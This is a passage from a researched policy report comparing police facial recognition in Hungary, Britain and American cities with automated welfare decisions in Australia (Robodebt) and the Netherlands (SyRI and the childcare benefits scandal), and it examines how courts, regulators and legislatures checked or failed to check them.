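Simon, Iwańska and colleagues (2025), in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, describe how Hungarian police use facial recognition. Police take a still image, for example from their video of a march, and send it to a system run by the country's forensic institute. The software converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which of them, if any, is the suspect.

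Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, called Hungary's facial recognition plan illegal and told Euronews (2025) that it would be the "first big test" for the EU. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, also thought that Article 5 prohibited the plan, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. The Commission's spokesperson was more cautious, saying that its legality depended on whether police used the technology live or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

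Simon and colleagues argue that the identification was live. The Commission's guidelines treat identification as live unless the delay is long enough that the person has probably left the scene. Hungarian police could apparently connect directly to the institute's system and identify a marcher within moments, but Simon and colleagues inferred this from the legislation and had asked the police to confirm it. If officers waited until the next day, the ban would probably not apply, although each marcher could receive the same fine.

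A second dispute concerned the word "criminal". The Act's ban covers law enforcement against criminal offences, and Hungary calls attending a banned march an infraction. Simon and colleagues reply that the Court of Justice considers the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as what national law calls it. Theirs is the better reading, because otherwise police would need a judge's approval to scan a crowd for a murderer but not to scan it for jaywalkers. If the ban does apply, none of its exceptions covers a peaceful march.

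Hungary also benefited from the Act's timetable. The bans had applied since February 2025, but the penalties did not start until 2 August, and Budapest Pride took place on 28 June. The police banned the event even though the city's mayor had declared it a municipal one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). About a quarter of a million people marched. The police did not intervene, and prosecutors later dropped proceedings against the organisers, according to *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026).

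Campaigners had asked the Commission for urgent measures, but it had not replied when the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote about the case. In September, police banned another march, planned for 4 October in Pécs. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* called for an infringement case before the march. On 21 October, 17 days after the planned march, Hungary's parliament adopted a national law to implement the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Section 3(2) and Section 10 of Act LXXV of 2025*. The Commission is not known to have opened a case against Hungary under the AI Act.

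The Commission did win a case it began in July 2021 against the child protection law. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2026 that the law's restriction on content for minors violated EU law. The ruling undermined the legal basis for banning Pride, but it took nearly five years and did not concern face recognition.

Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government the same month, and Péter Magyar took office as prime minister in May. The 2026 Budapest Pride went ahead without restrictions. Yet the face recognition power was still in force that June, when six rights groups asked the new government to repeal it, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). They wanted a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology.

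Bayer (2026) reported in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* that Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 on 13 October to reform the child protection law. The reform removed the ban on portraying or promoting homosexuality. It is unclear whether parliament has also repealed the power to use face recognition for every minor offence.

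## Police facial recognition in Britain and in American cities

London's police first scanned a crowd with live facial recognition in August 2016. British forces now scan millions of faces a year, but Parliament has still not passed a law specifically for the technology. San Francisco instead banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, before its use became routine, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. The known breaches of most American bans amount to a handful of searches, but New Orleans police received live alerts for two years despite a city ordinance.

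### How a live deployment works

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's force, usually parks a van with cameras on a busy street for about five hours. Officers first load a watchlist of people they want to find, such as suspects and missing people. Software compares each passing face with every face on the list and scores how similar they are. When a score reaches a threshold the force has set, officers nearby receive an alert. They compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. If a face matches nobody on the list, the system deletes the passer-by's data immediately, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case about the Met's rules.

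As with Mobile Fortify, a higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed matches. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm the Met and South Wales Police were using. At a threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000 people, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000.

Even that low rate can produce dozens of false alerts in a large crowd. At the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival, in August 2026, the Met's cameras scanned about 293,000 faces in two days. At one error per 6,000 faces, officers would have received about 49 false alerts. They received about 220 correct ones, so nearly a fifth of all alerts would have been wrong. If only ten people on the watchlist had come, 49 of 59 alerts would have been wrong with equally accurate software.

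The Met actually used a threshold of 0.64 at the Carnival and confirmed only one false alert.

### Arrests and errors in London

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment from 6 January to 16 October. The entries add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces scanned, 2,878 alerts and about 1,490 arrests. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false, or one for every 273,000 faces. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned just over three million faces, made 962 arrests and had ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

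Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in a six-month pilot, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same period a year earlier. The arrests are stronger evidence than the fall in crime, because a year-on-year comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes.

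Results elsewhere were much worse. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police on London's railways spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. At the Met's 2026 rate, scanning the same number of faces would have led to about 160 arrests. The benefit seems to depend heavily on where police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist.

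The Met's figures also leave out the wanted people the cameras missed, and not every arrest leads to a conviction. Even a very low error rate would matter more if scanning became permanent. If cameras across London scanned five million faces a day, the 2026 rate would produce about 18 false alerts daily, or more than 6,000 a year.

Those errors may fall disproportionately on black people. Eight of the ten people in the 2024–25 false alerts were black. The Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant because the sample was so small. Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. If black people were 13.5 per cent of the crowd, as they are of London's population, the chance of eight or more in ten would be about four in a million. If they were half the crowd, it would be about one in 18. More than half of deployments took place in areas with a higher share of black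 residents than the city's average, according to research by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, cited in the Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial*. This could explain part of the imbalance, but it also means that black Londoners are more likely to be scanned.

In February 2024 facial recognition software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, with a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and asked him to prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The officer's check is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but an officer may also find it hard to tell brothers apart.

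### Why Ed Bridges won and the scanning continued

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, was present when the force's cameras scanned a shopping street that December and a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. With lawyers from Liberty, a civil rights group, he brought what the group calls the world's first legal challenge to the technology. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal on 11 August 2020.

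1. **Privacy.** The force's policies fell short of the clear rules required by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because they left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
2. **Data protection.** The force had to assess the risks to people's rights before it used the system. Its assessment wrongly assumed that the scans did not infringe Article 8, so it failed to address the risks properly.
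3. **Equality.** Public bodies in Britain must consider whether their actions might discriminate. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, which it considered a trade secret, but the judges held that this did not excuse the force from its duty.

The court declared the force's past use unlawful but did not ban the technology. It did not find that the software was biased, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate. Police could correct all three faults without Parliament, by writing clearer policies, doing a better assessment and testing the software. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued national guidance in 2022, and South Wales Police resumed live scanning that year. According to Computer Weekly,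 the government later told a parliamentary committee that this guidance and independent testing had solved the problems in the case.

*Bridges* changed police conduct. For example, the laboratory's 2023 test gave forces evidence on bias that South Wales Police had lacked. But the ruling required clear rules without settling how strict they had to be, and the police still wrote them.

### The challenge to the Met

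Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to rule that the Met's policy was too vague. They lost on 21 April 2026. The judges considered only a revised policy the Met adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson.

The policy allows live scanning in three situations: at crime hotspots or places where missing people are likely to be, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Carlo and Thompson argued that the definition of a hotspot was loose enough to let officers scan across much of London. The High Court found that the force chose hotspots using crime data, intelligence and its collective experience. Senior officers also had to authorise each deployment and consider whether it was proportionate, including its effect on protests. The judges called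 this "a far cry" from relying on one officer's hunch.

The court did not decide whether the scans were proportionate or discriminatory, because the claimants had not argued either point. It also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy could cover. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

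The Met relied on the hotspot rule for 280 of its 295 deployments in 2026 and on the rule on events for the other 15. None depended on intelligence about where a particular person would be.

In theory, a court can still stop the Metropolitan Police from breaking its facial recognition policy, but the force can rewrite that policy. The High Court upheld the policy without deciding whether Parliament should set the rules instead.

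### What the regulator can see

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, can order a police force to stop using personal data unlawfully, but so far it has mostly audited and advised. It made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

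Essex Police found possible problems with accuracy and bias in its live facial recognition and paused deployments on its own initiative before the regulator's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reported that the last deployment before the pause was the force's 77th. Essex had at least looked for a problem and acted on what it found, as *Bridges* required.

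A regulator can also miss problems if it relies on police to report them. Forces across Britain use a different algorithm to search the Police National Database for faces after a crime. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had only just learned of historical bias in that algorithm, despite regular contact with police and the Home Office, the interior ministry. The ministry has tested a replacement, which forces can start to introduce in 2027.

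### The planned British statute

Ministers used to insist that Britain already had a "comprehensive legal framework" for facial recognition. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described the existing rules as "a vast patchwork system" and promised new legislation. The government had consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. Its consultation paper noted that Parliament had already set rules for how police take and keep DNA and fingerprints, so a law on biometrics would not be new.

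The plan would create an independent watchdog, require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and give police a legally binding code of practice. In extreme cases the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. That would be an improvement, because the watchdog could act without waiting for someone like Thompson to sue.

The planned test for using the cameras looks weaker. Police could scan an area only when they believe wanted people could be there. The Met's watchlist has about 18,000 faces, so officers could reasonably believe this about almost any busy street in London. Limiting the watchlist to serious offences, as the EU's AI Act does for live scans, would restrict police more.

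In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but listed several gaps. He asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. By 17 November the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is due to contain the new rules. Eight days later the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including facial recognition.

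The police are expanding their use of facial recognition before Parliament votes on the bill. In June 2026 the Met announced a major expansion in the West End and Soho, which critics called "rushing ahead", according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). The government also spent £11 million to triple the number of scanning vans in England and Wales. By the time Parliament votes, facial recognition will be an established service that ministers have praised and paid for, which makes a strict limit less likely.

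### How American surveillance ordinances work

American cities can regulate their police departments, and many have done so through a model law that the ACLU began promoting in 2016. Before a department buys or borrows a surveillance tool, it must publish a policy and a report on the likely effects. The city council then holds a public hearing and votes. If the council approves the tool, the department must report on its use each year. Some ordinances also let individuals sue over violations.

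San Francisco's ordinance of May 2019 contained all of these elements and also banned city departments from using facial recognition or information obtained from it. Within months the city had to amend the ban because its staff carried iPhones that unlock with a face scan. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, also passed bans in 2019, and Boston, Portland, Minneapolis and others followed over the next two years.

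Council approval gives elected officials a decision that British councillors and members of Parliament never had. The police have to make their case before they depend on the tool, when officials can still easily refuse it.

### What happened after the votes

Police in some of these cities asked neighbouring agencies to run face searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done so at least five times since the city's ban, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches since that city restricted the technology in 2020. The searches were few, but the cities did not discover them through their own public reports.

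Reporting requirements have had their own problems. Young, Katell and Krafft found in 2019 that Seattle's ordinance, which was aimed at surveillance equipment, could overlook the algorithms inside that equipment. A 2020 New York City law requires the police to disclose surveillance tools but not to seek approval for them. The city's investigations department concluded in 2022 that the disclosures were too general. The police had often grouped different tools under one policy, so readers could not tell what each tool could do.

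A San Francisco case also tested the private right of action. During the protests over George Floyd's killing in 2020, the city's police watched a business district's private cameras live for about a week without the approval the ordinance required. Three activists sued. The right of action spared them the standing problem that has defeated many American surveillance cases, but a judge ruled against them in 2022 because of a broadly worded exemption for surveillance technology that a department was already using. The police had used the same cameras for one day in 2019, before the ordinance took effect.

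### New Orleans

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising, the council voted 4–2 to relax the ban. Officers could ask a state intelligence centre to identify a suspect in a violent crime from a still image. Trained examiners had to check the match, and the police had to report these searches to the council. The ordinance still forbade using facial recognition for surveillance.

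These legal searches achieved little at first. Politico counted 15 completed requests, nearly all about black suspects, in the reports for October 2022 to August 2023. Nine produced no match. Three of the six matches were wrong, and the searches led to one arrest. The council and the public could judge the results because the ordinance required the police to report them.

Police were also receiving face matches from a system outside the city government. Project NOLA, a non-profit organisation run by a former police officer, operates thousands of cameras on homes and businesses. About 200 of them could recognise faces. From early 2023 the software compared passers-by with the organisation's own watchlist of suspects. When it found a match, it sent an alert with the person's location to officers' phones.

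The Washington Post revealed this in May 2025. It found that the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, none of which appeared in the department's reports to the council. Some were for non-violent offences, for which the ordinance did not allow even a search from a still image.

The city had not bought the cameras, so the council had no purchase to approve. The police department said it did not own or manage Project NOLA's system. But the ordinance restricted how police used facial recognition no matter who owned the cameras, and officers who acted on live alerts were using it. The ordinance more likely failed because the council depended on the police to report their own violations, and there was no penalty that might have made them careful.

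Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after the system had been running for two years and the newspaper had begun asking questions. Project NOLA kept its system on, and its cameras spotted two of the ten men who escaped from the city's jail that May. One was soon recaptured. In June the council began debating whether to legalise live alerts, much as Congress had legalised wiretapping after it was exposed.

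### Which bans were loosened

| Place | Original limit | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 2021 law that in effect barred local police from using facial recognition | Permitted for set purposes from July 2022, with accuracy standards | Police wanted it for investigations |
| New Orleans | Ban in 2020 | Searches for violent crime suspects permitted in 2022 | Rising murders |
| California | Three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras from 2020 | Lapsed in January 2023 | The legislature did not renew it |
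| San Francisco | Council approval of surveillance tools from 2019 | Voters let police try new tools for up to a year before approval, in March 2024 | Concern about crime |

Apart from California's, these changes were democratic decisions to accept more surveillance in return for safety. Voters are entitled to change their minds, and a limit can be enforceable without being permanent. But San Francisco's amendment gave up the ordinance's main advantage, because a council that reviews a tool after a year will face police who already rely on it.

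California's ban expired, so no one had to defend repealing it. Its expiry date meant that supporters of the limit had to win a vote to keep it, whereas Section 702's expiry date puts that burden on supporters of surveillance.

### Wrongful arrests and the Detroit settlement

American police mostly use facial recognition after a crime, to identify a face in a security video. The search may cover millions of photographs. If the offender's photograph is not among them, the software returns the people who look most like the offender, and a witness who sees one of them in a line-up may well be misled by the same resemblance.

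In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop, after a false facial recognition match. He had not been in the shop. Another false match led Detroit officers to arrest Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. In Jefferson Parish, outside New Orleans, a false match led to a warrant for Randal Reid, who spent six days in jail in Georgia for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited.

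Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities over more than two decades and found in 2024 that police use of facial recognition was associated with lower rates of violent crime, particularly murder. An earlier study by several of the same researchers linked it to wider racial gaps in arrests. Neither study can fully rule out other differences between the cities, but together they suggest that the technology can help police and still burden some racial groups unfairly.

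Detroit never banned facial recognition. In June 2024 it settled Williams's lawsuit by agreeing that officers would not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. The city also agreed to review cases going back to 2017. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. The settlement permits far more than San Francisco's ban, but it states exactly what officers may not do, and Williams's lawyers can return to a judge if officers violate it. The lawyers also have a good chance of learning about a breach, because a wrongful arrest is hard to hide.

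### Did banning first work?

San Francisco's five known requests in about five years are very few compared with the 4.65 million faces the Met scanned in less than ten months. The comparison somewhat overstates the bans' effect, because police in American cities without one have rarely scanned crowds openly either. Still, a ban makes it hard for a department to run visible patrols with camera vans, publish its arrests and build public support, which is how live scanning became normal in London. The bans did not prevent police from quietly using systems run by others.

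City bans also bind only the city that passes them. Minneapolis has banned its police from using facial recognition since 2021. But federal immigration officers could still scan residents' faces with the Mobile Fortify app during Operation Metro Surge in Minnesota, and the city council had no power to stop them.

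## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Three automated welfare systems in Australia and the Netherlands ran for between four and seven years before anyone stopped them, although unlawful welfare decisions should be easier to stop than secret surveillance. People usually find out when a welfare agency has wronged them, because a payment stops or a bill arrives, and they have standing to sue because they can show a financial loss.

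The software in these cases was simple by today's standards. Australia's Robodebt scheme did little more than division. The Dutch government described SyRI, its system for flagging likely fraud, as a "simple decision tree". The risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal learned from past cases, but it only scored application forms. The cases matter because their institutional record is now nearly complete, showing who knew about the problem, who could act on it and how long they took.

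### How Robodebt created false debts

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefits depend on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a shortcut called income averaging. It took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. She has no income in the 13 fortnights she claims for, so she is entitled to the full amount and owes nothing.

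If her employer reported only the yearly total, the system would spread the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 in each. On that income she would have been entitled to A$50 a fortnight. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. A 10 per cent penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435.

For years before Robodebt, officials compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to open a file and contact the person or the employer. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to the overview by the later Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). This was about 14 times the earlier rate.

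The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. People had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the welfare department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. When someone did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

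### The warnings that failed to stop it

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services first warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the Act. In February 2015, officials told two ministers, including future prime minister Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed on 20 February that officials should work on the necessary changes.

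By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. A bill would have had to change people's past entitlements, and the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament. Without a bill, the government also avoided a debate in which someone might have asked whether the debts were real.

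People who received debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. Other members reached the same conclusion. The tribunal did not publish welfare decisions at this first level. The government could have appealed to a higher level, where the ruling would have become public, but it never did. It accepted each loss and continued to use income averaging against other people. The scheme continued despite "numerous" such decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

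The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the scheme in April 2017 but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, told the Department of Social Services in a draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

### From a court concession to a second settlement

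In 2019 Victoria's legal aid service took two cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt and argued that there was nothing left to decide. In the second, the government cut Deanna Amato's debt from about A$2,750 to A$1.48 after finally asking her employer for her payslips. But it had already taken her tax refund, so she still had a claim for interest.

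In September 2019 the government's solicitor-general advised that relying on averaging alone was unlawful. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop doing so, and on 27 November it conceded Amato's case and the court declared her averaged debt invalid. The Social Security Act had always required the use of actual fortnightly income, so the government had been breaking an existing rule. It had avoided a public ruling for years by conceding to the few people who challenged it.

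The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). APRA (2024), the Australian financial regulator, reports that in 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

Victims had also brought a class action. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement that gave them A$112 million in interest, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In the judgment approving it, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) thought that a blunder was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy on the evidence then available.

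The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the victims' lawyers had not seen, and the victims appealed against their own settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, the largest class-action settlement in Australian history according to de Silva's *Robodebt scandal*. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. The opening summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) refers to "ministerial incompetence" and to knowledge of the scheme's unlawfulness or reckless indifference to it. Because the parties settled, nobody had to prove those claims at trial.

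### What the Royal Commission could do

A royal commission is a public inquiry that can force witnesses to testify and agencies to hand over documents. The royal commission into Robodebt began in 2022, after a change of government, and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Its July 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

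Commissioner Catherine Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also found that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner, the tribunal and the office that supervises government legal work had failed to hinder the scheme. She concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

A royal commission cannot punish anyone, and the consequences for individuals were mild. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. Those still employed faced reprimands, fines or demotion, but the inquiry could not penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

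### SyRI and the secret risk model

In the Netherlands, opponents of SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system) persuaded a court to strike down the law that authorized it. The system let the social affairs ministry combine records from tax offices, benefit agencies, city governments and others to find people who might be committing fraud.

One of the earlier, cruder versions was a project called Waterproof, which from 2005 compared benefit claimants' water use with their declared living arrangements in 65 municipalities. Unusually low use might mean that a claimant lived elsewhere, or that she often stayed with a sick parent. The data protection authority criticised the project, and officials moved the matching into a separate environment they called the "black box".

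Parliament gave SyRI its own legal basis from January 2014. The rules allowed the ministry to use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. That year the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on draft laws, warned that it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out, but the government adopted the detailed rules in September.

SyRI gave people points for risk indicators, with more points for rarer indicators. Anyone whose total reached a set threshold became a potential hit. An analyst removed apparent mistakes, and the ministry then sent a risk report on each remaining person to the agencies involved. The agencies could use the report for 20 months, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

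A group of civil rights organisations sued in March 2018. Dutch law lets such organisations sue on behalf of the public, so they did not have to find someone whom SyRI had flagged. The court ruled in favour of the organisations but dismissed the claims of two individuals who had joined the case. In the United States, the challengers in *Clapper* lost because they could not show personal harm.

The court ruled against the SyRI legislation in February 2020, largely because the system was secret. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion, but they could not check whether the system was really a simple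 decision tree, whether its indicators worked or whether it was free of bias. The government admitted that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which increased the risk that the system would link poverty or an immigrant background with fraud.

The secrecy also left people unable to defend themselves, since they could not explain a low water bill, for example, without knowing that it had been counted against them. The law did not make up for this by requiring independent review of each project in advance. Instead, it let the agencies that wanted the data decide whether they needed it. The court concluded that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

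The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and they did not forbid risk profiling. They also refused to order the government to publish the model or delete the data. Their reasoning could allow a partly secret system if other safeguards compensate, such as an independent inspector who can examine it. This sensibly addresses the government's concern about fraudsters, because it allows scrutiny without showing them how to avoid detection.

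The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued. Rotterdam and some other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, under pressure from the lawsuit.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The childcare scandal caused much more harm. The Dutch government pays families an allowance in advance for part of their childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. For years the tax administration, which runs the allowance, applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a family received €15,000 in a year but could not prove that it had paid the last €500 of its own share, the administration could demand the full €15,000 back. Officials labelled many parents fraudsters and refused them payment plans.

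From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to score applications for childcare allowance, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two otherwise identical applications could receive different scores. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax administration had kept data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people after it no longer had a reason to.

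The risk model chose applications for review, but the all-or-nothing rule turned small errors into ruinous debts. Many of the worst-affected families came under suspicion without the model, when officials investigated a childminding agency and treated all its clients as likely fraudsters. Removing the nationality indicator from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but the families it selected would still have faced the same rule.

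Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, warned in March 2017 that it had treated parents at one agency wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman also called for compensation. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten worked for two more years to establish how widespread the problem was.

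Parents could go to court, but for years this did not help them because judges accepted the government's reading of the law without testing it. The Council of State, the highest court for disputes over the allowance, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed smaller repayments all along.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Elections were already due two months later. Rutte's party won them, and he led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation, partly because the Dutch state has immunity for such acts.

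The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022 it fined the administration another €3.7 million for a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom officials suspected of fraud, many of them wrongly. Together the fines came to less than 0.5 per cent of what the state has since paid the parents.

### What compensation can repair

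Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been harmed. The government promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim, and about 69,500 parents had applied by the end of 2023, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site. By the end of 2025 the state had paid more than €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 per victim, the finance ministry told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

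That number may be far too high. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 each, payments to these parents would total at least €600 million. The ministry replied that it could not draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money.

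The wrong payments also delayed help for the real victims, some of whom are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. But the foundation that handles many of the claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen is the minister now trying to speed up the process. In 2017, the tax administration ignored her advice to compensate parents.

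A court may extend the state's liability. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to written questions to the government (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

The Netherlands and Australia balanced speed and accuracy differently when compensating victims. The Netherlands paid a large flat sum to everyone it recognised as a victim, which got money to people sooner but cost far more than necessary if NRC's sources are right. Australia's second Robodebt settlement lets victims choose a fixed payment between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment with payments expected from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 and chooses the assessment may wait 12 years to be compensated.

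Money cannot repair all of the harm. Australia's Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In the Netherlands, parents lost homes, jobs and marriages.

Compensation is also a weak deterrent, because taxpayers pay it years later, usually under different ministers. The government expected the welfare package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, put the cost of addressing the injustice at about A$2 billion. The people who proposed the scheme paid none of that, though finance officials who remember the cost might be more careful.

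### How long each system ran

| System | First use | First warning | First ruling against it | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | March 2017, by a tribunal in private; November 2019, in court | November 2019 |
| SyRI | 2014 under its own law; earlier versions from the 2000s | 2014, from the Council of State | February 2020 | February 2020 |
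| Childcare risk model | 2013 | 2017, about the treatment of parents | July 2020, by the data protection authority | July 2020 |

Each system ended quickly once a public ruling came or was clearly about to come. Most of the delay came earlier, while the government kept the method secret or avoided a decision. As with the American surveillance programmes, faster legislation would have done little to shorten that delay, because the Australian statute, the European Convention and the Dutch ban on discrimination were all in force before the software was introduced.

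### Whether Australia changed

Australia abandoned income averaging and replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that have significant legal or policy implications, so a ruling like Carney's would now be much harder to keep from the public.

But an appeal still depends on the person knowing that software may have caused the error. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) tests the reformed system against an imaginary flawed scheme and asks, among other things, how citizens would discover that it was automated. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies allowed to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

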